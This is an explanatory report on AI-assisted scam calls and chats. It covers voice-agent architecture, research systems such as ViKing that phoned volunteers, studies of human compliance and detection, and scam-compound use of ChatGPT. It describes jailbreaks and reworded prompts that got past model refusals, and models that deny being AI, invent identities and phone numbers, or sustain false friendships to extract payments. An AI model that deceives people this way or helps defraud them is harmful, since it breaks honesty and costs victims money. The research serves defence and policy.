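# Misuse of AI assistants and voice models for scam calls, and what restricting their release can prevent

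## What is an AI scam call, and who controls the model behind it?

An AI scam call is a fraudulent phone call in which software does some or all of the caller's work. For example, a fraudster might read out lines drafted by a chatbot, or leave the whole conversation to a program. These calls are a form of voice phishing, or "vishing", in which the caller poses as someone else to get money or information. Voice phishing doesn't require AI, and *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) describes it as pervasive worldwide.

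In a hypothetical fully automated scam call, a retired teacher answers the phone to a calm AI-generated voice claiming to be from her bank's fraud team. No human speaks to her during the call. The voice stops when she interrupts, and it answers her question about a recent purchase. Four minutes later, she reads out a code that has just arrived on her phone, and the automated caller uses it to enter her account.

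### The parts of the call

Speech recognition turned the teacher's words into text. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, composed each reply from that transcript and the fraudster's instructions, and speech synthesis read it aloud. A phone connection, which usually comes from a separate business, carried the sound. OpenAI's guide *Realtime API with SIP*, for example, tells developers to buy a phone number from a provider that converts calls into internet traffic. Some systems also have tools, such as a web browser, that the program could use to try the code on the bank's website while the teacher was still on the line. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built a research system of this kind from a voice model, browser tools and a short set of instructions for each scam, and most of their code dealt with live audio.

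If the caller had posed as the teacher's son, the fraudster would also have wanted voice cloning, which uses a recording of a particular person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. A call from "the bank" needs no cloning, because the teacher does not know what the bank's staff sound like. Limits on cloning therefore do not affect that kind of call.

Engineers call the sequence of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis a chained or cascaded system. Most deployed voice systems work this way, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) defines the alternative, a speech-to-speech model, as one that processes and generates speech directly. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that chaining adds delay and lets errors build up from one stage to the next. If the recogniser gets one digit of an account number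 wrong, the language model works with the wrong number. Many chained systems also wait for the other person to finish before they respond, whereas a "full-duplex" system can listen and speak at the same time. That difference is shrinking, because *DuplexCascade* makes a chained system full-duplex by splitting the conversation into very short turns.

A chain also loses tone of voice, because a transcript does not record it. Speech-to-speech models keep the tone but do not necessarily use it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems in the role of a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer for a customer who sounded frightened. Three systems approved the transfer in all five runs, and the other approved it in four of five. Yet three of the four could reliably identify the fear when asked about it directly.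 When explicitly told not to act on the words alone, most of the systems escalated the frightened call in most runs. Five runs per condition is a small sample, and the voices were synthetic, but the default behaviour hardly varied.

The design also affects who can notice a fraud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, another developer guide, recommends the chain to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages or replace each component independently. This lets an honest company check a reply before the customer hears it, but it also lets a fraudster get the language model, the voice and the phone number from three different suppliers. The company that supplies the voice then receives the sentences to read aloud, but not what the victim says. With a single hosted speech-to-speech model, both sides of the conversation pass through one provider's computers.

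### From Google Duplex to voice agents on sale

Google Duplex is a well-known early example of a program that phones people. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, announced it on 8 May 2018 as a system for booking hair appointments and restaurant tables and asking about opening hours. Speech recognition fed a neural network that Google had trained on anonymised phone conversations, and synthetic speech read out its replies. The engineers limited it to a few narrow tasks, and it could not hold a conversation outside them. A human operator took over bookings it could not complete. To make it sound natural, the engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s and, in some situations, cut its response time to below a tenth of a second.

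Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calls at a developer conference, and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected in particular to the hesitation sounds, which she saw as a way to deceive the person on the line. In its announcement, Google had promised only to experiment with the right approach to transparency. Within days, it said it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in".

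Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, reported that by late June Duplex opened its calls by saying that it was an automated service and was recording. Google kept the hesitation sounds. Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, told reporters that people had hung up on an earlier, stiffer prototype, and that the success rate rose with each step towards natural speech. Huffman's defence and Tufekci's complaint both rest on the fact that people stay on the line with a voice that sounds human.

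Google still offers automated calls to businesses and still discloses that they are automated. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) announced AI calls to local businesses for all Search users in the United States. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) described a store-calling feature that runs on Duplex, upgraded with Gemini, Google's current family of models. The sample call openings that Google publishes for businesses state that the caller is an automated service, and a Google help page explains how a business can opt out.

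The larger change since 2018 is who can run such a caller. In 2018, Google had no plans to let outside developers use Duplex. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published on 10 September, offers developers a full-duplex voice model that supports phone calls, at $0.05 a minute. The model can pass harder reasoning and tool use to a second model, including one from another company. The voice for a four-minute call costs 20 cents, excluding the second model and the phone line. Developers who want a custom voice have to ask OpenAI's sales staff whether they are eligible.

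When a company rents out a voice model, the customer largely decides whether the model discloses that it is AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, put questions from real people to six speech models that were playing roles such as a customer service agent. When asked directly whether they were AI, the models said so in 10% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions of the best performers, three speech models and three text models, telling them never to say that they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Asking is also a weak test because only 31% of the benchmark's participants thought to ask outright, and they did so least often in scenarios of deception, such as scams. *RealityTest* cites the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act as laws that now require AI systems to disclose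 what they are. Those laws can bind a restaurant-booking service, but a caller who is already committing fraud has little reason to obey them.

### Hosted and open-weight models

GPT-Live-1 is a hosted model, which means it runs on its provider's computers and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without further contact with its developer.

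A host can intervene during the call. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for the same family of voice models, describes checks on what the user says and what the model produces. If a check finds possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. OpenAI also monitors use and can act against accounts. This is OpenAI's description of its own controls, and it shows what a host can do but not how often it catches fraudsters. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that nobody can contain open-weight models after release and that others can retrain them to get past built-in safeguards. A summary of this year's international safety report by IISD, a sustainable development institute, says that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

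| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The provider, through training and through separate filters | The developer, through training before release only; the user can train the refusals away |
| Log the conversation | The provider | Only the user |
| Ban a user | The provider, by closing the account | Nobody |
| Update or withdraw the model | The provider, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |

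The table leaves out a common arrangement, in which people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of on their own machines. That company has the powers in the middle column only while the customer stays, because a customer whose account it closes can download the same model and carry on. In a chained system, different parties may control different parts. A fraudster could pair a hosted language model with a downloaded voice model, and the company behind the language model would have no control over the voice.

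People often call all downloadable models "open-source", which is usually too broad. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) reserve that term for models whose essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, are public under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them for any purpose. They add that experts still disagree about which components must be available. By their definition, only some open-weight models are open source. For fraud, the weights matter most because they are enough to run and retrain the model. Some people may not consider a model open source if its licence forbids criminal use, but the licence will not stop a criminal who has the weights from using them.

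### Four situations that look alike

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its input and output, checking that a person has consented to having their voice copied, or monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The phrase "AI scam" covers at least four situations, and only one of them requires a jailbreak.

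**Tricking a hosted assistant.** The fraudster disguises or reframes a request that the assistant would normally refuse until it complies. Fang and colleagues did this in an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a standard jailbreak because the model refused in some circumstances to handle other people's login details. The provider still has the account and a record of the conversation, so it can learn from the attack, fix the weakness and ban the user.

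A fraudster can avoid openly requesting help with fraud by asking for innocent-looking pieces of a scam, such as a translation or a polite customer-service message. Each request would be ordinary from an honest user, so the fraudster does not need to get around the model's refusals. The provider could detect the purpose only from the pattern of requests or from other signs about the account, and stricter refusals would mostly block honest customers. A test that counts how often a model declines openly criminal requests does not measure this kind of misuse.

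**Running a downloaded model.** A fraudster who runs an open-weight model has no account to lose, and no provider filters the conversation. The model may still be trained to refuse, so the fraudster may have to jailbreak or retrain it, but can do so in private and as many times as it takes. Computing power is the remaining constraint. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of what people can do with modest computing power, simulated the computing load of a fully automated call in a cloned voice. The system making the call has to transcribe the victim's speech, compose an answer and speak it within seconds.

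**Deceiving a company's own phone agent.** Banks and other firms now use voice agents to answer calls, and a fraudster can phone one and pretend to be a customer. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated such attacks on a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm, with agents built on seven models from 2024 and 2025. When the agent could read customer records directly, the attacker got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts, depending on the model. When the agent could only query the database, without seeing the underlying records, no attempt succeeded against any model. Attempts to talk the agent into granting powers the caller should not have still worked in 3% to 15% of cases.

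The attacker in those trials was an AI program, but when Li and colleagues used people instead, the people got past the identity checks more often. A bank can therefore lose money to this kind of call even if no fraudster has access to an AI model. The bank also decides how much of the customer's record the agent can see, which was the decision that mattered most in the experiment.

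## Can an AI system carry out a scam call, and do people believe it?

The hypothetical caller that robbed the retired teacher had to persuade her to read out the code, then use it on the bank's website before it expired. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately, and a system can have one without the other. A fraudster can supply the missing ability, for example by letting the software talk and typing in the code by hand, so a system that does poorly on one kind of test could still be used in the scam.

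### Performing the actions

In October 2024, Fang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o with a web browser could complete the practical steps of a scam. Their agent attempted five scams, five times each. It tried to transfer money out of a Bank of America account, transfer cryptocurrency, get into a Gmail account, get into an Instagram account, and obtain a gift card while posing as the IRS. A researcher played a credulous victim talking to the agent. The team checked the outcome on the real website or app, so the bank scam succeeded only if the money moved.

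The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 runs, or 36%. It got into the Gmail account in three runs of five, completed the Instagram and cryptocurrency scams in two each, and completed the bank transfer and gift card scams in one each. There were too few runs to rank the scams reliably. The one successful bank transfer took 26 browser actions and about three minutes. The agent failed at several steps, including twice at entering the amount, but tried again without losing track of the conversation. A successful run cost less than $0.75 on average, but that figure leaves out the failed runs, which a fraudster would also have to pay for.

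Many of the failures began with the agent mishearing something. In the Gmail scam, for example, it got a username or password wrong but did everything else correctly. The bank's complicated website caused errors in the browser steps instead. Fang and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound for later agents because they expected models and browser tools to improve. The 36% figure is now two years old and probably a poor guide to what a 2026 model would achieve.

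The victim in the experiment had decided to cooperate before the call began, so the experiment did not test persuasion. The software completed the scam 36% of the time with a victim who gave it everything it asked for.

### Keeping a fraudulent conversation going

The newest test uses 2026 models, but in text conversations rather than phone calls. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Kimi K3, played an online marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam. The instructions were plain and included no jailbreak. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn.

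How often the scam worked depended heavily on the buyer. When the seller went along with the scam, the three more trusting buyers paid in 87% to 92% of conversations. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign of a real and traceable person, paid in 21%. Some models met that demand by inventing a person. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16. A human buyer could have tried calling the number, but the buyer in the experiment could only use the chat.

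Several models scored low more because they were unwilling to carry out the scam than because they were unable to. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed that the buyer would pay on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing.

The 61% is not an estimate for human buyers, because Squire instructed the simulated buyers to want the furniture and to pay once they had certain reassurances, and their instructions mentioned a simulation. Because the same model played both sides, it is also impossible to tell whether the seller was skilled or the buyer was gullible. The experiment is better evidence about the sellers. Most of these models could answer objections, stay in character and steer towards a payment, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The language model in a chained voice system also works in text, so the same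 models could presumably do this on the phone if the speech recognition and synthetic voice kept up.

### Live calls to people playing a role

A Portuguese research system called ViKing has made scam calls to people as part of a study. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of that study, first posted in September 2024 as *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. ViKing chains together commercial services: Google's speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, an ElevenLabs voice and a Twilio phone line. Connecting them took about 1,000 lines of code. GPT-4-Turbo's safeguards blocked the team's first, openly deceptive instructions but not a reworded version.

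The researchers could not ethically try to steal real information, so they asked 240 paid volunteers to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each volunteer received a sheet of fake company details, some of them confidential, and then took three calls from ViKing. Two were harmless, with ViKing posing as a courier in one and a potential business partner in the other. In the third, it asked for confidential information. It posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's direct phone number, as IT support to get the secretary's password, or as the human resources department to get the secretary's social security number, which US fraudsters use for identity theft. The volunteers did not know that the callers were AI or that one of them was malicious.

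ViKing obtained the confidential item from 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. The researchers had divided them into four groups of 60 and given each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Gave the phone number | Gave the social security number | Gave the password | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
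| The same advice, with examples of confidential information | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| A video on careful sharing, and news that phone fraudsters had targeted the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Each combination of warning and target covers only 20 people, so a difference of ten percentage points is two volunteers. The largest single drop, from 85% to 40%, is still informative. A general rule about confidential information barely protected the chief executive's phone number, and the disclosure rate fell only once the examples mentioned direct phone numbers. Most people know that a password is secret, but a secretary whose job is to help callers may not think of the boss's number that way until someone points it out.

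The 52% is weak evidence of how a real secretary would behave. The volunteers had nothing to lose, and the first group's only instruction was to be professional, which many probably took to mean being helpful. The researchers excluded 20 people whose answering machines took the call, so the rates apply only to calls that someone answers. The decline from 77% to 33% is firmer evidence than either number alone, because all four groups shared the same artificial set-up. Figueiredo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by age, gender, education or profession.

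Of the 116 volunteers who did not disclose the item, 48 put the caller off, for instance by suggesting an email to the company's general address or a colleague who could help. ViKing usually hung up at that point. It had instructions not to insist too much, because earlier versions had kept trying and made calls long and expensive. A human fraudster, or a system with different instructions, might have tried again.

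Some of ViKing's other failures were technical. When people spelled out a password or number character by character, it often mistook a pause for the end of the answer and interrupted them. These interruptions occurred in only 45 of the 720 calls, but in the password calls they were associated with failed attacks. GPT-4o had similar trouble in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, where misheard usernames and passwords spoiled many runs. Fraudsters often want exact strings of characters, which are hard to pass on by voice.

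ViKing also improvised, with mixed results. When one volunteer asked for a full name and email address, it invented both. When another asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made up a name and a history of meetings, and the volunteer ended the call. Once it introduced itself by the name of the person it was calling.

In a quarter of the calls, ViKing took more than 2.1 seconds to reply on average, and three-quarters of the volunteers reported delays, even if only occasional or rare ones. These weaknesses are specific to a chained system that used a 2023 language model and took strict turns in conversation. The full-duplex voice models now on sale should be less likely to mistake a pause for the end of an answer.

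A longer-lasting limitation is that voice AI systems tend to respond more to what people say than to how they sound. The systems that approved the frightened customer's transfer did this, and Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes the same pattern when systems guess a speaker's accent and age. An AI caller may therefore miss that someone is elderly or starting to doubt unless they say so, whereas a human fraudster can hear it and change approach.

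An attack call cost the researchers about $0.39, of which 72% was for the ElevenLabs voice. They estimated that each successful attack cost $0.50 in the group given the weakest warning and $1.16 in the group given the strongest, so the stronger warning more than doubled the cost but left it low. By September 2026, KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) had reported a criminal product built on a similar combination of commercial services.

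### How 4,100 people responded to recorded scams

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls, which allowed a much larger sample. They recruited 4,100 people to represent adult internet users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each participant listened to one recording or read one transcript, then answered questions about it. The recordings used six AI voice models, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Sesame and Play.AI, with human speakers for comparison. Four of the eight authors work at Meta.

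The five scam stories were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. Across all five, 16.5% of participants would or might do what the caller asked.

That number includes people who answered "unsure" as well as people who answered "yes", so it is an upper limit on the share who said they would comply. Participants were also answering about a hypothetical situation. They took no calls, and nobody asked them for real money or a real password.

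Compliance varied widely between the stories. The sister in distress, in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs, had the highest rate at 36.1%. Heiding and colleagues report that the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister as for MasterCard, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the MasterCard story. The odds are the number of people who would or might comply divided by the number who would not.

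The experiment cannot show whether voice cloning accounts for the 36.1%, because the sister's story differed from the MasterCard story in both the voice and the plot, and a relative in trouble is a powerful plot in any voice. The participants were also judging prepared recordings, so they presumably had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's. A good copy of a voice they had known for decades might have worked better, or worse if they had noticed something wrong with it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), which used ElevenLabs' software and more than 200 speakers, listeners generally did poorly at identifying cloned voices, but that doesn't show whether they would send money.

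The three stories with an unknown caller (MasterCard, Gmail and the donation request) can be compared more cleanly because they all used the same five AI voices, so a difference between them comes from the story. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation as for MasterCard, while Gmail and MasterCard did not differ significantly. When a human read the donation request, 32.6% would or might comply, which is close to the rate for the cloned sister. A caller with a sympathetic request can apparently come fairly close to the study's highest rate without cloning a voice.

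Participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed, and how they felt about the caller. Of these ratings, persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not participants believed the voice was human. This fits the comparison between stories, but this evidence is limited because the same person supplied both the rating and the answer about complying, and someone inclined to comply will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. The four ratings also rose and fell together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. In the ViKing study, people who found the voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed the information, with a correlation of about 0.2, so realism seems to help the caller a little.

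The best AI voices performed about as well as human ones and occasionally slightly better. In neutral recordings with no scam, Sesame's model and the ElevenLabs clone sounded as human as a real person's voice. Heiding and colleagues use estimates of cost and profit to support their conclusion that the main danger at present is cheap automation. They see no sign yet of superhuman persuasion. This is consistent with earlier evidence from *Aegis*, in which human attackers did better than an AI attacker against simulated company phone agents.

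It is unclear whether real calls would succeed more or less often than these recordings. A recording cannot answer a doubt or press a hesitant listener, which should lower compliance. But the participants risked nothing by saying yes, and all of them heard or read the scam, whereas many people would not pick up a real call. A more realistic design is to call people without warning. Tu, Doupé and colleagues did this in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* in 2019, before language models could hold such conversations, running ten phone scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university. ViKing's volunteers, by contrast, had agreed to take part in research and knew that calls were coming.

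### Can people tell that the caller is a machine?

Participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, and 66.3% of the time for Sesame's model, the hardest to detect. General suspicion explains these results better than skill does, because participants recognised real human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. A listener who answered "AI" every time would score 100% on the AI voices and 0% on the human ones, and these participants leaned in that direction. If the two kinds of recording count equally, their accuracy was between 47% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

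People with more experience of AI were no better at detecting it. Those who never used AI detected it 54.4% of the time, and frequent users 51.2%. People who never used voice assistants detected it 53.9% of the time, and frequent users of voice assistants 46.1%. These rates are useful for comparing the groups with each other, but not for comparing them with the overall rate for voices, which was 70.3%. They are so far below that rate that they probably cover a different set of answers, perhaps including transcripts, for which detection was 53.0%.

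The lower figure for transcripts also suggests that sound gives people some reason for suspicion. In interviews accompanying the survey, several people said the voice had made them suspicious of an AI call, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing.

Suspicion of real voices appears to be growing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners on recordings that included the output of 138 speech systems. Accuracy on genuine speech was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in a similar test in 2021, while accuracy on fake speech was about the same. Even 64.1% is far above the 24.3% to 45.8% in the phishing study. Part of the gap may be due to participants in that study sensing a fraud and concluding that the caller was a machine. Heiding and colleagues found that callers received worse ratings on every measure when they read a scam than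 when they read something neutral.

A much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite tendency. The researchers played 16 clips to 22 people in the United States, each the opening 10 to 15 seconds of a scam call about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery or a prize. They produced every script in an AI voice and a human voice, with a calm and an urgent version of each. Listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure".

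On average, participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. The researchers call this worse than chance, which they set at 50%, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time, so 37.5% is not evidence that people do worse than guessing.

Their second calculation is more useful because it separates the ability to tell voices apart from a habit of giving one answer. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is how often listeners call an AI clip AI, and the false-alarm rate is how often they call a human clip AI. The measure, known as d′ ("d-prime"), converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first:

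d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure d′ shows how well listeners tell AI voices from human ones. It is zero if they answer "AI" equally often for both kinds of clip, and 2 if they are right about 84% of the time on both. Bhatti and colleagues found a value of about zero. The rates for voices in the larger phishing study give a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.4, assuming that everyone who failed to recognise a human voice answered "AI". Neither group of listeners could reliably tell the voices apart, although one was inclined to answer "AI" and the other slightly inclined to answer "human".

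Listeners' explanations help to show why. They often took pauses, stumbles and "um"s as signs of a real person, and treated very smooth or flat speech as artificial. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, much as Google's engineers had done for Duplex in 2018. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. The human speakers were reading their hesitations from a script, which may have made them sound less natural than real callers.

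Listeners were confident in many of their wrong answers. For two of the AI clips most often mistaken for human, half of the listeners said they were very confident in their answer. The nine people who had attended cybersecurity training identified an average of 6.4 of the 16 clips correctly, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. The study had only 22 listeners, two human speakers and two AI voices, so these percentages should not be applied to the general public. The study is useful mainly because its results agree with those of much larger studies.

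Recognizing an AI caller also protects people less than one might expect. After the ViKing calls, the researchers told the volunteers that the callers had been AI and asked when they had begun to suspect it. 56% said immediately, and another 26% said after a few exchanges. The remaining 43 people suspected it later or never. Since 124 people gave up the confidential item, at least 81 of them must have reported suspecting early. Hindsight may have inflated these answers, and the question did not separate the malicious call from the two harmless ones. Still, many volunteers seem to have given the information to a caller they thought was a machine.

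Honest companies use automated callers too. Some listeners in the study by Bhatti and colleagues labelled a clip as AI simply because they assumed banks make calls that way.

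## Which AI tools do fraudsters use in practice?

Researchers built nearly all of the AI callers described so far. The evidence about which tools fraudsters choose is patchier, and comes mainly from former scam workers, victims' complaints, and AI companies that have found fraudsters among their customers. Most of it concerns written scams, and there is much less on phone calls. The best-documented tool in written scams is ChatGPT, OpenAI's hosted assistant, which usually helps a human fraudster instead of replacing one.

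### Inside the scam compounds

The most detailed account is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025). Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders of scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run online fraud. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

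The compounds in the study run "romance-baiting" scams, in which a scammer befriends a stranger by text message over weeks or months and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Low-level workers find the victims and build the friendship, following scripts and playbooks. Once a victim trusts them, these workers hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who takes the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended victims. Gressel and colleagues consider this work easy to automate because it is repetitive, scripted and text-based.

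From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to translate messages into and out of languages they did not speak, polish rough drafts into a particular style, and draft replies from the chat history. They pasted text into ChatGPT and copied its answers back out. One insider who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

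Thirty of the 34 reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. They also had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes most sense for hosted models, but the syndicates may not have distinguished these from models they could run themselves, or may not have wanted the trouble of running one.

Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for the occasional video call in which a victim wanted to see the person they were talking to. One insider described a team of men who posed as soldiers and shared a laptop with a face-swapping program, so that several of them could appear as the same person. The insider did not name the program, but the dedicated laptop suggests that it ran on the machine itself.

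More ambitious automation was rarer. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders reported experiments such as using a model to vary the opening messages or to help one worker answer several victims at once. Some described bots that sent the first greeting before a person took over. Gressel and colleagues heard of no compound that had automated the whole friendship with a victim. In every insider's account, senior staff handled the final stage, when a mistake could waste weeks of work.

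It is striking that all 34 interviewees agreed, but they were not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording. Some insiders may also have used "ChatGPT" to mean AI chatbots in general, as people do with a dominant brand. The finding is still credible because it does not depend on any AI company's records, and OpenAI has separately found scam workers in Cambodia among its users.

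### Why the syndicates still use people

Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its programming interface. Workers do use ChatGPT daily, but they can translate with an ordinary consumer account at little cost, whereas the operator of an automated system pays for every message it reads and writes. The comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expect it to change as prices fall and police raids make large compounds harder to run.

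The comparison may not hold for phone calls either. A worker in a compound can hold dozens of text conversations at once but only one phone call. Automating a call therefore saves more labour per victim than automating a chat, and ViKing's attack calls cost less than 50 cents each. A syndicate that finds AI too expensive for texting might still find it worth the price for calls, so the implications of cheap labour for release policy depend partly on the kind of fraud.

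### Could the AI do the befriending?

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the work that the compounds still give to people. They told volunteers that the study was about how relationships form online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the agent's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations and filled in during outages. Additional software imitated human texting habits, such as pausing before replying.

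Both partners followed a week-long plan that was based on scammers' playbooks but limited to platonic conversation. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, a stand-in for the fake investment platform. The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust. The difference in reliability ratings was not statistically significant.

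The trust ratings are firmer evidence than the app installations. Only 22 people completed the study, so the installation percentages represent about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partner's. On an exact test for paired answers, that difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four also installed the AI's app. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may simply have found more useful.

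The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part during their normal working day. Professional scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, a difference Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that a 2025 model could keep up a false friendship for a week with volunteers who had agreed to talk every day, but not that AI would outperform the scammers it might replace. Real targets can stop replying, and many do so early on.

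The AI's main advantage seems to have been its attentiveness. Volunteers described it as a good listener and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called the experience "almost addictive". Several briefly suspected that it was a machine but accepted its denials. When the researchers revealed that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. As with the volunteers in the ViKing study, hindsight probably made the signs look more obvious than they had been.

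Texting also hides weaknesses that people would notice on a phone call. Nobody is surprised when a friend takes a few minutes to answer a message, but the people ViKing called noticed far shorter pauses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a language model can write than of how well it would do in a live conversation.

### Could a filter recognise the scam?

In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues ran scam dialogues through three filters that developers can add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They did not want to send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write the dialogues, 250 of each kind. Experts on romance-baiting reviewed a random 40% of the romance dialogues for realism. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any of its messages.

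| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's headline result is that the filters detected 0% of the romance-baiting dialogues. The table shows some flags, but the researchers examined them and judged them all to be false alarms. In one case, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The romance dialogues had 210 to 350 turns each, so there were many chances for a false alarm.

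The test was also hard because the dialogues covered only the early stages of the scam and contained no theft. A filter that reads one message at a time would have had to treat ordinary kindness as evidence of fraud. Llama Guard did much better on the tax scams, which were short, urgent and threatening. Many scam calls are more like those. The other two filters missed the tax scams completely because they were built to detect toxic and harmful speech, not fraud.

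Besides using these filters, a company that hosts a model can look at patterns across an account, which is how OpenAI has caught the operations described below. The models' own safeguards did little to help the person on the other end of the chat. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times per question. None ever admitted it. The newer models in *RealityTest* did only somewhat better under a similar instruction.

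### What OpenAI found among its own users

OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes two fraud operations in detail. OpenAI traced both to Cambodia, and both relied on advertisements, websites and messaging apps instead of phone calls.

The first, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", was a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The fraudsters used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements that directed targets to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT handled some of the replies and one of OpenAI's models generated others automatically. A supposed mentor eventually pressed the target to pay for a series of invented tasks, each more expensive than the last.

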